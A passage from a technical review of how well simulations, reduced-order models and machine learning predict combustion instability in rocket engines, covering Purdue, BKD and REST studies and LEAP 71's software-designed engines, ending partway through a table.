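Purdue's variable-length combustor has become a standard test for simulations. Its methane version burns only gases, so analysts don't have to simulate drops or very dense fluids. Sharma, De and Kumar (2024), in *Investigation of injector-coupled combustion dynamics in a methane-oxygen combustor*, simulated this version with a 12-centimetre oxidizer tube, a length at which the combustor had been unstable in every test. They chose among three meshes by how much of the turbulence each resolved, not by how well each reproduced the pressure record.

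In the simulation, a lengthwise oscillation arose spontaneously in the chamber at 1,520 hertz, about 9% above the measured 1,400. The pressure swung by up to about 5 atmospheres from peak to trough, or 30% of the mean. These swings matched the measurements fairly well, though the upward peaks were too small. Sharma and colleagues attribute the frequency error to assuming that no heat escaped through the walls and that all the fuel burned. Both assumptions make the gas too hot, which raises the speed of sound. If temperature were the only cause of the error, the absolute temperature would have to be about 18% too high.

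An engineer could have calculated nearly the same frequency without an LES. The lowest lengthwise mode of a chamber closed at both ends has a frequency of c/(2L), where c is the speed of sound and L is the chamber's length. With the sound speed of 1,150 metres per second that Sharma and colleagues use and a length of 38.1 centimetres, the formula gives about 1,510 hertz.

The simulation covered only one tube length, so it did not test whether the method could predict which lengths are stable. The real combustor was almost quiet with a 19-centimetre tube and strongly unstable with a 14-centimetre one. A simulation that oscillated at every length would have done just as well in this comparison. Another group, led by Srinivasan, simulated both stable and unstable conditions, but according to Sharma and colleagues, the simulated oscillations were too high in frequency and too low in amplitude.

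The simulated oscillation's amplitude has depended heavily on the combustion model. According to Zhan and colleagues, Sardeshmukh's group got closer to the measured amplitude than earlier simulations of the same kind by using a chemical mechanism with 31 species. Pant's group used flame tables that left out flames that were going out. In its simulation, the flame stayed attached to the step where the chamber widens, and the oscillation was too weak.

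Researchers can disagree about whether a simulation succeeded if no error limit was set in advance. Nguyen's group simulated the Purdue combustor with a flame table that included extinction. Zhan and colleagues, who include Nguyen, write that the amplitude agreed well with the experiment. Sharma and colleagues, apparently describing the same simulation, write that the amplitude was too low.

Several groups have reproduced the oscillation but attribute it to different causes, including the structure of the flame, a delay before the gas ignites, flames that go out and relight, and the timing of pressure pulses in the oxidizer tube. Sharma and colleagues add that the tube and the chamber resonate at the same frequency, so pressure waves return to the injector from both sides at once. Methane that has built up there then burns violently. These may all be parts of one process, but a designer who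 wants to stop the oscillation has to know which part to change, and a good match in frequency and amplitude does not identify it.

In 2011, Yu and colleagues at Purdue called it "unrealistic" to expect accurate amplitudes or growth rates, and checked whether their simulations reproduced trends. In the experiments, a chamber with a smaller step at its entrance was less stable than one with a larger step. The simulations gave the same ranking, and their oscillations started without any imposed disturbance. They also reproduced the effect of changing the oxidizer inlet. A designer could use such a ranking to choose between two injectors even if both predicted amplitudes were wrong, but it would not show whether the better injector was good enough.

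In work from 2024, JAXA engineers simulated the same Purdue combustor at ten oxidizer temperatures. The oscillations were strong between 720 and 1,200 kelvin and weak at 700 and 1,300. The combustor normally receives its oxidizer at about 1,030 kelvin, well inside the unstable range. The predicted drop from strong to weak oscillation between 720 and 700 kelvin is precise enough that test firings at those temperatures could easily prove it wrong.

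### Comparing groups

In October 2010 the Rocket Engine Stability Initiative (REST), a French and German network of companies, research institutes and universities, held a workshop on predicting instability in the Purdue combustor. *Prediction and analysis of combustion instabilities in a model rocket engine* (Selle, Blouquin et al., 2014) compiles the work of five groups. One of them was Purdue, which had built and fired the combustor, so the test was not fully blind.

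The groups used two main approaches. Some calculated the chamber's acoustics, with or without the average flow of the gas, to map which tube lengths would be unstable. These calculations needed the flame's response to sound as an input, which is the hardest quantity to know before a firing. Large-eddy simulations did not need this input, but the groups used them mainly to study how the flame stabilizes and responds, rather than to make such maps.

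A later REST exercise shows how far groups can disagree. For a 2019 workshop, members simulated the same methane–oxygen flame from a single injector at about 100 atmospheres. They had no experiment to compare with, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the measurements. *REST HF-10 test case* (Schmitt, Kaess and colleagues, 2022) compared the results from four groups.

Two groups modelled all the turbulence and got flames about 150 millimetres long. The other two resolved the large eddies, one with LES and one with detached-eddy simulation, and got flames about 80 millimetres long. Three of the groups supplied heat-release data, and their rates along the chamber differed by up to a factor of two. Schmitt and colleagues call this a large remaining uncertainty, because heat release directly affects how strongly a flame drives sound.

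A factor of two is more than enough to change a prediction from stable to unstable. In the worked example of Crocco's time-lag model, the flame strengthened the wave at 150 per second while losses weakened it at 200. If the flame's contribution doubled, the wave would grow at 100 per second instead of dying out.

The two groups that used large-eddy simulation agreed on the flame's length but got different results near the injector. In one simulation, the oxygen jet stayed intact for longer and the flame's edge was sharper. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that the meshes and subgrid models caused the difference. It may matter a great deal, because about 80% of the driving in the 2016 BKD simulation came from the first 4 centimetres of the chamber.

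The groups also pulsed the fuel or oxygen flow by 10% to see how the flame would respond. In all the simulations, ripples travelled down the flame from the injector. When the oxygen pulsed at 5,000 hertz, one group's long flame shrank to about the length the LES had given, which nobody could explain. Schmitt and colleagues recommended that REST concentrate on the steady flame first, because most of the differences between the pulsed flames came from differences between the steady ones.

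### The BKD combustor

BKD is a harder test than the Purdue combustor because it has many injectors and a tangential instability. DLR notes that design criteria from the 1960s incorrectly predict that BKD is stable.

The table shows the verdicts from two sets of simulations.

| Simulation | Oxygen-to-hydrogen ratio | Hydrogen temperature | Real combustor | Simulated combustor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
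| Urbano and colleagues, 2016 | 4 | 94 K | stable | stable, even when disturbed |
| Urbano and colleagues, 2016 | 6 | 96 K | unstable by itself | stable until strongly disturbed |
| Schmitt and colleagues, 2017 | 6 | 58 K | stable | unstable by itself |
| Schmitt and colleagues, 2017 | 6 | 132 K | unstable by itself | stable |

When Urbano and colleagues ran their simulation without imposing a disturbance, the pressure fluctuations at both operating points stayed below about 0.3% of the mean. They then imposed disturbances shaped like the first tangential mode, with higher pressure on one side of the chamber and lower on the other. They tried amplitudes from 3.4% to 13% of the chamber pressure and let the flow evolve freely after each disturbance.

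In the simulation, every disturbance died out at the stable point. At the unstable point, small disturbances died out, but those above 11% grew into a limit cycle whose size did not depend on the initial disturbance. It oscillated at 10,700 hertz, 4% above the measured 10,260. At the stable point, the simulated frequency was 3% too high. The simulation also reproduced several features that experimenters had seen, such as the oxygen tubes resonating with the chamber and the flames in the middle of the chamber becoming much shorter.

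The simulation correctly found the second operating point to be less stable than the first, but it predicted that a disturbance would be needed to trigger instability there, whereas the real combustor became unstable spontaneously. An engineer who had run the simulation without a disturbance would therefore have judged both points stable.

Even the difference between the two operating points is less clear than it looks. The largest disturbance tested at the stable point was about 12% of the simulated chamber pressure, barely above the 11% threshold for triggering an oscillation at the other point. A slightly larger disturbance might have made the stable point oscillate too. The flame fed energy to the wave at both points, but at the stable one the losses exceeded that energy.

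The simulation may not have become unstable spontaneously because it left out the combustor's history. Engineers brought the real BKD to this operating point through a series of others over about 20 seconds, and by then the pressure was already swinging about 4 atmospheres above and below the mean. An LES cannot cover 20 seconds, so Urbano and colleagues started from a quiet chamber. But their threshold for instability was about 8 atmospheres above and below the mean, twice the swings in the real combustor, so history alone would not explain the difference.

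Simplified chemistry is probably not the whole explanation either. Zhan and colleagues describe a later simulation of BKD by Hwang's group that replaced instant reactions with a mechanism of 8 species and 12 reactions. It used the same turbulence model and the same kind of disturbance, which still had to exceed a threshold.

Urbano and colleagues found evidence that the flame responds more than proportionally to large waves, which can cause triggered instability. When they doubled the disturbance from 5 to 10 atmospheres, the flame supplied 4.9 times as much energy to the wave, compared with the 4 times expected from a proportional response. The evidence is weak because the figures are averages over 3 milliseconds in which the larger wave was growing and the smaller one was dying out.

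A simpler acoustic solver, using speeds of sound from the undisturbed flow in the LES, gave 10,400 hertz for the first tangential mode, closer to the measured value than the LES result. The solver did worse with the next mode. Switching between speeds of sound from the undisturbed and oscillating flows changed that mode's frequency by almost a tenth and also changed its shape.

### Removing the disturbance

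Schmitt and colleagues wanted the instability to develop without an imposed disturbance. Their 2017 simulation used about four times as many cells as the 2016 one. It also included wall friction and held the chamber walls at 500 kelvin, whereas the earlier simulation treated them as frictionless and perfectly insulated.

When Schmitt and colleagues simulated combustion with hydrogen at 58 kelvin, the pressure seemed to settle after a few milliseconds. After 10 milliseconds the oscillation suddenly grew, and by 17 milliseconds it had levelled off at about 13 atmospheres from peak to trough, roughly 16% of the mean pressure. With hydrogen at 132 kelvin, the swings stayed below 3 atmospheres throughout. If they had stopped the colder simulation after 10 milliseconds, they would have correctly predicted stability, but only because the run was too short to show the oscillation growing.

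In an earlier test on Mascotte, a French combustor with one injector, the same code produced a flame that agreed very well with photographs at two hydrogen flows. So a code can reproduce the average shape of a flame and still predict the opposite of the observed stability in a combustor with 42 such flames.

Schmitt and colleagues suspected that the mesh was too coarse in the narrow gaps through which the hydrogen enters. They still called the result very encouraging because, to their knowledge, no earlier simulation of a comparable hydrogen–oxygen combustor had become unstable by itself. The simulation improved on the 2016 one as a way of studying instabilities, but it was worse at showing which operating point to avoid.

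*REST HF-9 test case* (Schmitt and Staffelbach, 2022) supports the suspicion about the mesh. It reports simulations of an unstable BKD operating point that found the right dominant mode, the first tangential, strongly coupled with the oxygen tubes. Making the mesh coarser barely changed the average flow but could completely change the growth of the oscillation and its limit cycle. Analysts often check a mesh by seeing whether the averages stay the same, and that check would have missed the problem here. Because the paper simulated only an unstable case, it does not show whether the finer mesh would also correctly predict that a stable combustor is stable.

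The Technical University of Munich's *Combustion Instabilities in Rocket Engines* reports that researchers there used a method requiring less computation and correctly reproduced whether a DLR combustor was stable or unstable. They calculated its sound waves from linearized equations, which hold only for small oscillations. The result is promising, but analysts who know that exactly one of two operating points is unstable have an even chance of picking it by guessing. Designers need many more correct results before they can rely on the method.

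### More injectors, and methane

Analysts sometimes match an experiment by changing the model. In the 82-injector simulations that Zhan and colleagues review, the researchers got closer to the experiment by slowing the reactions. They learned from this that their model had burned the propellants too fast. But with a new engine, they would have had no measured mode to use in choosing the reaction speed.

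Zhan and colleagues' own ten-injector study has a similar problem. Its two combustion models predicted different dominant modes, with frequencies about a fifth apart. That gap is several times the percentage error for BKD, so frequency is easy to predict only once the analyst knows which mode will dominate.

Recent studies have simulated more conditions, often without a matching experiment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the Purdue design from one injector to five in *Interaction between acoustics and flame dynamics in a multi-element liquid rocket engine*. They use "full-scale" to mean that their simulation covers the whole of a model chamber 11.4 centimetres wide, not a flight engine.

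Liu and colleagues changed only the methane flow in their simulations. From a fuel-rich mixture down to half the ideal amount of fuel, the simulated chamber oscillated along its length. At 0.4 times the ideal amount, several oscillations combined into a pattern that never exactly repeated, and at 0.3 times, a weaker sideways oscillation dominated. Firings of Purdue's single-injector combustor cannot confirm these results, because that chamber is much narrower and has no neighbouring flames.

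Sharma, De and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Fuel Injection Temperature Dynamics on the Stability of Liquid Oxygen-Methane*, simulated a multi-injector combustor burning liquid oxygen and methane. Below a certain methane temperature, a strong lengthwise oscillation started on its own. Colder methane enters more slowly, as cold hydrogen did in the M-1, so it mixes less thoroughly with the oxygen. In the simulation, fuel built up near the injector, and the pressure wave periodically cut off the fuel flow.

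Tests of a much larger engine showed the same trend. Sharma and colleagues describe firings of a 600-kilonewton methane engine designed by the Beijing Aerospace Propulsion Institute. Engineers there found by testing that it became unstable when the methane was colder than about 220 kelvin. Because the simulation was of a different combustor, the firings support the trend but not the simulated temperature limit.

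Simulations with cold hydrogen have had mixed results. Sharma and colleagues describe a simulation of a DLR combustor with hydrogen at 45 kelvin, in which the pressure fluctuated noticeably although the real combustor had been stable. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to the simulation's fixed inputs, since conditions had been changing during the firing. The 2017 BKD simulation also oscillated with cold hydrogen when the real combustor did not, so the two errors may have a common cause. A simulation of a single-injector JAXA combustor with cold hydrogen predicted the right frequency but too low an amplitude.

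Few researchers have compared simulations with both stable and unstable firings of the same methane combustor. Pelenghi and colleagues did so in 2025 for BKN, DLR's single-injector combustor. They present the comparison as a way to learn the accuracy and limits of their models, a more modest aim than predicting the stability of a new engine.

### Full-size chambers

JAXA wanted to simulate a full-size chamber because, in its engineers' experience, combustion instability and local wall damage often first appear in full-scale tests. After numerical instability ended its first simulation of the LE-X, JAXA tried again the following year.

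The engineers started the second run by copying the solution for a single injector into every injector position. Within about 3 milliseconds, some pressure waves were spinning around the injector face while others moved in and out along its radius. The spinning waves also travelled up into the injectors. Engineers fear these kinds of motion in a real engine, and a simulation of one injector, or of a slice of the chamber, could not have produced all of them.

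But without resonators to damp them, the waves were unrealistically large and disturbed the flow through the injectors so much that the simulated engine never reached stable combustion. JAXA's engineers concluded that they would need some artificial damping to get through the start of the calculation. They did not compare frequencies or amplitudes with measurements, and called this essential future work. The run therefore could not show whether the LE-X was stable.

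Guo and colleagues simulated a 127-injector methane engine in 2025, but the run covered only about a microsecond, too short a time to fill the gap. JAXA's later work on instability returned to smaller combustors, including the Purdue one. This was probably sensible, because when a simulation of a full-size chamber gives the wrong answer, the error could come from the hundreds of injectors, the unsettled flow or the uncertain chemistry, and analysts have few measurements to show which.

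### Predictions made before firing

None of these studies predicted whether a new full-size engine would be stable and then had the prediction confirmed by a firing. The closest is the ignition model made after the Ariane 5 failure of 2001, but engineers built it from earlier firings of the same engine.

Someone may still have made such a forecast. The studies come mainly from universities and public research agencies, and they were not found through a systematic search for blind predictions. They leave out the US Air Force's work on combustion stability and engine companies' internal work. A company that had correctly predicted an engine's stability might well keep the method secret, and it would have even less reason to publish a failure, so the lack of published company results is poor evidence either way.

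Researchers who publish still describe prediction as a goal. Yu and colleagues listed the lack of a priori prediction among the major obstacles in 2011. Schmitt and colleagues wrote in 2017 of a "current inability to accurately predict" high-frequency instabilities, and researchers in the 2022 REST comparison still called predicting them a challenging goal. In its 2024 work, JAXA aimed to predict when oscillations begin in a single-injector combustor.

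For a convincing test, analysts would have to publish predictions of whether several engines or injectors would be stable before they were fired. If half the designs were unstable, someone guessing would get five in a row right about 3% of the time. But modern engine makers try hard to avoid unstable designs. If nine out of ten are stable, someone who always predicts "stable" has a 59% chance of getting five in a row right. Predicting damp times would be a better test, because a prediction of 10 milliseconds can be wrong even when the engine is stable. Analysts would have to predict a range, because one F-1 injector recovered in 10 milliseconds from one bomb and in 530 milliseconds from another of the same size.

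## Fast models learned from simulations and test data

Even an LES that always gave the right answer would be too slow for choosing a design. If a designer had five decisions to make about an injector, with four options for each, there would be 1,024 combinations. The 2016 simulation of BKD used about 800,000 processor-hours to let the flow settle at one operating point, so doing the same for every combination would take more than 800 million. The designer would also have to disturb each simulated chamber and repeat the work at other pressures and mixtures. A model that ran in one second would get through all 1,024 combinations in 17 minutes.

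A reduced-order model runs fast because it describes the whole chamber with a few dozen variables instead of millions. Engineers usually derive it from a small number of computationally demanding simulations.

### From a simulation to a few dozen equations

In *Data-driven reduced-order models via regularized operator inference*, McQuarrie, Huang and Willcox (2020) started from a two-dimensional simulation of one methane injector. It tracked eight quantities, such as pressure and temperature, in each of 38,523 cells, so each snapshot of the flow contained 308,184 numbers. The simulation covered 6 milliseconds in 60,000 steps and took about 1,200 processor-hours. They used the first 2 milliseconds to build the reduced model and the rest to check it.

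They first rewrote the snapshots in more convenient variables. For example, they replaced density with its reciprocal so that many of the flow equations contain nothing more complicated than products of two variables.

The next step, called proper orthogonal decomposition, finds a small set of patterns that can be added together to approximate every snapshot. Each pattern covers the whole chamber, and only its amplitude changes with time:

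q(t) ≈ a₁(t)v₁ + a₂(t)v₂ + … + aᵣ(t)vᵣ

Here q is the full snapshot, the v's are the patterns, and the a's are their amplitudes. The method picks the patterns that minimize the total squared error over all the snapshots. With 43 patterns, the sum captured 98.5% of the variation.

The model then needs equations for the 43 amplitudes. Since the original equations consist mostly of constant terms, linear terms and products of pairs, McQuarrie and colleagues assumed the same form for the small ones:

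da/dt = c + Aa + H(a ⊗ a) + Bu(t)

The symbol a ⊗ a stands for all products of two amplitudes, and u(t) is any outside influence on the chamber. Each of the 43 equations has 991 unknown coefficients in c, A, H and B. Operator inference uses least squares, the method often used to fit a line to points, to find the coefficients that best reproduce how fast the amplitudes changed in the simulation. *Learning physics-based reduced-order models for a single-injector combustion process* (2019) describes an earlier version of the procedure.

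A model with so many coefficients can fit the training data closely and still produce predictions that grow without limit. McQuarrie and colleagues therefore penalized large coefficients and rejected any model whose amplitudes exceeded a set bound at any point in the full 6 milliseconds.

Fitting the model took 0.6 seconds on one processor core, and running it took 0.4 seconds. An older approach, projection, puts the sum of patterns directly into the original flow equations. It needs access to the simulation program's code, and for the same problem it took about 30 minutes on two 20-core machines.

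The fast model's pressure predictions stayed close to the simulation's for all 6 milliseconds, though the size of the swings was sometimes off after the training period. Its detailed temperature predictions became much less accurate as soon as that period ended. Temperature is harder to predict because pockets of flame drift, break up and never return in quite the same shape, whereas pressure waves fill the chamber and repeat, so a few patterns describe them well.

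### A three-dimensional combustor

*Reduced operator inference for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2021) applied the method to a three-dimensional simulation of part of Purdue's variable-length combustor. The simulation had 18 million unknowns and took 45,000 processor-hours to cover 5 milliseconds. The reduced models were trained on the first 3 milliseconds and simulated all 5 in a few seconds.

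| Patterns | Coefficients per equation | Pressure error during training | Pressure error afterwards | Temperature field after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1,327 | 1.5% | 3.2% | about as good as before |
| 75 | 2,927 | 0.7% | 1.8% | much worse |
| 100 | 5,152 | 0.8% | 1.7% | much worse |

The largest model had more coefficients per equation than the 3,000 snapshots could determine. By the end of the run, it predicted temperatures of absolute zero in some regions and 3,000 kelvin in others, well outside the simulation's range, even though its pressure error was the lowest of the three models.

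The small pressure errors are weaker evidence about instability than they look. In both the flat simulation and the Purdue one, the analysts made the pressure at the downstream end rise and fall by 10%, at 5,000 hertz in the first case and 2,000 in the second. The reduced models received this oscillation as the input u(t). They therefore predicted the chamber's response to a known wave, but a designer wants to know whether a wave will start and grow without being driven.

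The speed-up also excludes the time taken to run the simulation that supplied the snapshots. If a new injector needs new snapshots, the designer avoids simulating only the later part of each run.

The same method works on much larger simulations. *Distributed computing for physics-based data-driven reduced modeling at scale* (Farcaș, Gundevia and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a rotating detonation rocket engine, in which detonation waves circle the chamber by design. The data had 76 million unknowns per snapshot, and the fitting took 13 seconds on 2,048 cores. The model ran 90,000 times faster than the simulation. Nobody had to impose the waves in this case, but the model was trained on two turns of the wave pattern and tested only on the next one, at the same flow rate and mixture.

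### Outside the training data

Huang and Duraisamy (2023), in *Predictive Reduced Order Modeling of Chaotic Multi-scale Problems Using Adaptively Sampled Projections*, investigated why such models fail by simulating a simple example, a single flat flame moving along a line one centimetre long. They took patterns from the first part of the simulation, the training period, and measured how well any combination of them could match the later part. The error jumped from under 0.1% to over 10% once the training period ended, even when it covered 78% of the record.

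A better method of fitting could not have reduced this error, because it was the error of the best possible combination of the patterns. The patterns contained sharp flame fronts where the flame had already been, and adding them together cannot make a sharp front somewhere new.

Huang and Duraisamy addressed this problem by letting the patterns change while the model runs. At each step, their adaptive model solves the original flow equations in a small sample of cells, compares the result with the patterns' prediction, and corrects the patterns. Every few steps, it does this for all the cells and chooses a new sample.

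They tried it on a flat injector simulation the same size as the one McQuarrie and colleagues used. After training on 0.01 milliseconds of data, the adaptive model followed the next 6 milliseconds, with errors of 5 to 8% in the strength of the pressure fluctuations and 13 to 15% in the strength of the temperature fluctuations. They then abruptly raised the oxidizer flow by half, without retraining the model, and the flame went out in both the full simulation and the adaptive model. When they halved the flow instead, both showed stronger burning.

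Because of this extra calculation, the adaptive model ran only 9 or 18 times faster than the simulation, depending on how often it updated every cell, whereas the fixed model had been close to a million times faster. Predictions are therefore fast for conditions that the analyst has already simulated, but still take a lot of computing time for new ones.

In 2026, Gatza and Huang tried to train fast models without simulating the full engine. They divided a flat seven-injector combustor into injectors next to a wall, injectors in the middle, and the chamber with its nozzle. They trained the injector models on groups of two or three injectors, then connected copies of them to a model of the chamber. Training the chamber model still required simulating the whole combustor, but with the fast injector models already in place.

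This combustor oscillated sideways on its own, so the test was closer to a designer's problem. When Gatza and Huang shut off the fuel to one or two injectors, the main oscillations became stronger and dropped in frequency, and the connected model reproduced both changes. When they made the recesses of the two outer injectors 50% longer, the oscillations weakened, and the model reproduced that too, again without retraining.

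The connected model ran 7.7 times faster than the full simulation. If that factor held for a full-scale engine, Gatza and Huang's estimate of more than 10 billion processor-hours would fall to about 1.3 billion. They checked the model only against the flat simulation, whose results might well differ from those of real hardware. They next plan to model, in three dimensions, a nine-injector combustor that experimenters have already fired.

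### Extracting the flame's response

A designer who only wants to know whether oscillations grow can take a shortcut, and put just one flame's combustion response into an acoustic model of the chamber. Laurent extracted such a response for a methane flame in the Mascotte combustor, by pulsing the fuel flow in an LES at various frequencies and strengths. The result is a flame transfer function:

F(f) = (q′/q̄) / (u′/ū)

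The numerator is the relative change in heat release, and the denominator is the relative change in the speed of the incoming fuel. F gives a strength and a delay for each frequency f, whereas the n–τ model uses the same strength and delay at every frequency. Laurent also wrote an acoustic program that accepts such responses and can handle complicated chamber shapes. An engineer can then change the chamber's width or add an absorber without simulating the flame again, as long as the flame stays the same.

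That condition may not hold. *On the two approaches for the combustion instability predictions* (2025) compared the shortcut with a direct LES of a combustor with a long flame. Unlike the direct simulation, the shortcut gives a growth rate for each acoustic mode, but it leaves out how sound in the chamber acts back on the flame. In the direct simulation, the region of fluctuating heat release widened sooner along the chamber. For a rocket with hundreds of injectors, the response of one isolated flame also leaves out the effects of neighbouring flames.

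Running one simulation per frequency is slow, so analysts would like to pulse the flame at many frequencies at once. In *Fundamental Insights into Combustion Instability Predictions in Aerospace Propulsion*, Huang found that doing so improved the reduced model of a simple one-dimensional equation.

Simulations sometimes yield a rule that takes almost no computing to apply. After simulating the Purdue combustor at ten oxidizer temperatures, JAXA compared three times: how long a pressure wave took to travel through the oxidizer tube, how long the propellants then took to react, and the period of the chamber's first lengthwise mode. In the strongly oscillating cases, the first two times added up to almost exactly the third. In the two quiet cases, at 700 and 1,300 kelvin, the sum was longer than that period. The rule fits these ten simulations well, but the reaction time came from the simulations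 themselves. A designer would need another way to estimate it before using the rule on a new injector.

### Neural networks

A neural surrogate is a network that learns from simulations to predict the state of a flow a short time ahead from its current state. The analyst feeds each prediction back in to get the next one, so errors can build up. Unlike operator inference, the network doesn't need anyone to choose the form of the equations. Gatza and Huang object that it therefore may not conserve mass, usually works only within a narrow range of conditions, and needs a lot of simulation data.

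*AI-Powered Surrogate Modelling for Multiscale Combustion* (2026) collected 125 studies of machine-learned combustion models, but the studies' data and validation methods differed too much for all their results to be compared directly.

In *Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up REALM, a common test for neural networks that predict flows. They argue that the field suffers from an "illusion of mastery" because researchers mostly test networks on simplified flows and often measure speed-ups against slow conventional solvers. They trained more than a dozen kinds of network on REALM's 11 sets of high-fidelity simulations, which include cryogenic rocket combustors and have up to 12 million cells.

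Errors grew quickly in the harder cases, which had three dimensions, fast chemistry or irregular meshes. Making a network larger helped less than choosing a suitable structure. Even networks whose output correlated closely with the simulation could miss short-lived features and get totals over the whole flow wrong. This is a serious weakness for predicting stability, because Rayleigh's integral is one of these totals, and less than a thousandth of the heat release can sustain an oscillation.

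To build a physics foundation model, researchers train one large network on many kinds of flow, then adapt it to a new problem with a little extra data. This could help with engines, where data are scarce, if what a network learns from other flows also applies to burning sprays at high pressure. Mao and colleagues note that large public collections such as The Well consist mostly of standard problems with simplified physics. REALM tests networks on new runs of a scenario they have trained on, so a good score would not show that a network trained on one combustor can handle another.

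### Combining models with cheap experiments

All the models so far give a single answer, and a designer also needs to know how far to trust it. Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible values for a model's parameters and use data to narrow it:

p(parameters | data) ∝ p(data | parameters) × p(parameters)

The last factor describes what the engineer believed before the test, and the one before it describes how well each set of parameters explains the measurements. *Bayesian operator inference for data-driven reduced-order modeling* (2022) applied this to the flat single-injector simulation. It produced a distribution of coefficients rather than a single set, drew 100 sets from it and ran a reduced model with each. The prediction is uncertain where the 100 runs spread apart. But all 100 models assumed that the equations contain only constants, linear terms and products of pairs of variables.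 This assumption was the largest source of error, so the runs could give similar results and still be wrong.

The same formula works with measurements in place of simulated data, which would suit the automated laboratory experiments that Juniper and Sujith proposed. To see how much cheap firings can add, suppose that growth rates measured on a small combustor vary by 100 per second from one firing to the next, about as much as in Purdue's two firings with the 10.2-centimetre tube. Suppose also that the full-size engine's growth rate differs from the small combustor's by an unknown amount, typically 100 per second.

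| Firings | Remaining uncertainty about the engine (per second) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 small | 141 |
| 25 small | 102 |
| 2,500 small | 100 |
| 25 small and 1 full-size | 71 |

After the first few dozen small firings, further ones are almost useless, and one full-size firing helps more than thousands of them. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Repeating a cheap experiment averages out its scatter but does not reduce the difference between the experiment and the engine. To reduce that difference, engineers need a better theory of scaling or data from larger hardware.

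### Warnings from a running engine

Machine learning has had more direct success in detecting that an engine already on the test stand is about to become unstable. *Early Detection of Thermoacoustic Instabilities in a Cryogenic Rocket Thrust Chamber* (2020) used pressure records from BKD. The method measures how often the pressure signal returns close to an earlier state, because combustion noise becomes more regular as an instability approaches. A support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two classes of examples, then checks whether the signal resembles the start of an instability.

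The method predicted six of eight instabilities 200 milliseconds ahead, with few false alarms. That is about 2,000 cycles of BKD's main oscillation, and perhaps enough time for a controller to change the mixture. With only eight cases, however, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 35% to 97%. The method also seemed to transfer well to other injection systems, although the paper warns that machine learning can do badly on inputs unlike its training data.

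*Machine Learning Methods for the Design and Operation of Liquid Rocket Engines* (2021), an overview of DLR's work, describes such warnings as part of active control systems. It also says that, despite progress, engineers still had no reliable way to predict high-amplitude instabilities.

An early-warning system can protect expensive hardware and make a test campaign safer, but it is trained on firings in which a combustor became unstable, so it cannot replace such tests. It also relies on the combustor approaching instability gradually. When a bomb or a sudden blockage triggers an oscillation, the pressure may show no warning signs beforehand.

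### Why weather forecasting is ahead

The atmosphere is also turbulent, yet AI models now forecast hurricane paths better than older methods, according to the news agency AFP (November 2026) and the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (September 2026). So turbulence alone does not prevent a learned model from making useful predictions.

These weather models learned from decades of observations. Mao and colleagues name ERA5 as the standard data set for weather and climate. It reconstructs the whole atmosphere for every hour since 1940, giving about 750,000 snapshots of the same planet. Forecasters can also check every forecast against the actual weather within days.

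Early warning on a test stand is more like hurricane forecasting than predicting instability before an engine is fired is. Both hurricane forecasts and early warnings use measurements of something already happening, whereas a designer has to start from a drawing because there are no measurements of the engine firing yet.

An equivalent archive for engines would need high-speed pressure records from thousands of firings of many different designs, stable and unstable, and the exact dimensions of each injector as built. Even thousands of tests may cover only a narrow range of designs. Most of the tests in the F-1's Project First, for example, used nearly the same injection pattern. Modern engine makers avoid designs they expect to be unstable, so their records probably contain few of the failures a model would learn most from.

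Some of this material is public, including Rocketdyne's old reports and published results from small combustors such as BKD and Purdue's. Most of the rest is probably in the hands of engine companies and government laboratories. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their records private, and US export controls restrict sharing technical data about rocket engines even when a company wants to publish. A company that fires engines every day might be able to train a useful model on its own family of designs, but outsiders would have difficulty checking how well the model worked on any others.

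Simulations could fill some of the gaps. They give the temperature and composition everywhere in the chamber, which no set of sensors can measure, and an unstable run destroys no hardware. One of REALM's authors works for LandSpace, which makes the Zhuque-3 rocket, but the benchmark's data all come from simulations. A network trained on simulations also learns their errors. One trained on the 2017 simulations of BKD would have predicted that the stable operating point was unstable and the unstable one was stable.

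ERA5 is partly a simulation. Its makers run a physical model of the atmosphere and continually correct it with observations, a technique called data assimilation. The model fills in what the instruments missed, and the observations keep the model accurate. *Improving Reduced-Order Rotating Detonation Engine Models with Data Assimilation and Machine Learning* (2026) applies the technique to a simple model of a detonation engine, but corrects it with data from a more detailed simulation. To do the same for a real combustor, engineers would have to correct millions of simulated cells using a handful of instruments, even on one as well equipped as BKD, and the result would describe only engines that had already been fired.

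## Could AI designers do without full-scale firings?

Engineers test-fire rocket engines for three purposes. During development, they fire one candidate design after another to find one that works. They then fire the chosen design across its operating range, often with bombs, to verify it. They may also fire an individual engine before it flies to look for faults in its parts or assembly. Most of the roughly 2,000 Project First tests were part of the search for a stable F-1 design. The Viking acceptance tests at Lampoldshausen checked individual injectors of a settled design.

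AI could make some of these firings unnecessary, but others would still be needed. A reliable simulator might replace much of the search, but it would not reveal a metal chip stuck in one engine's fuel channel.

### Engines designed by software

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, probably has the longest public record of software-designed rocket engines. Its program, Noyron, takes a few requirements, such as propellant, thrust and chamber pressure, and produces a complete engine shape for a 3D printer. Co-founder Lin Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media that Noyron, which press reports often call AI, consists of algorithms, physics, logic and rules, and that the same input always gives the same output. It is therefore very different from a language model, so its record is evidence about automated design but little evidence about superhuman intelligence.

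The first Noyron engine ran on 14 June 2024 at Airborne Engineering, a test site in England. It burned kerosene and liquid oxygen and produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, less than a thousandth of the F-1's. According to TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test*, a reporter watched it fire for 3.5 seconds and then for 12, and the engine was undamaged. Airborne Engineering's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024) confirms the thrust and a long burn.

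LEAP 71 had changed the propellants only two weeks before manufacturing began, and Noyron redesigned the engine for the new ones. The company says Noyron designed the engine without human intervention. The University of Sheffield, whose team prepared the engine for firing, credits its own guidance and experience with making the engine work the first time.

| Date | Engine | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
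| June 2024 | 5 kN, kerosene | two burns, no damage |
| December 2024 | 5 kN aerospike, kerosene | one burn, hotter than intended |
| December 2024 | three bell-nozzle engines | all fired |
| about the end of 2025 | 20 kN, methane | steady operation, combustion efficiency above 93% |
| about the end of 2025 | 20 kN aerospike, methane | one burn, trouble at start-up |
| planned for 2026 | 200 kN aerospike, methane | built by March 2026 |
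| planned for 2029 | 2,000 kN, methane | large part printed |

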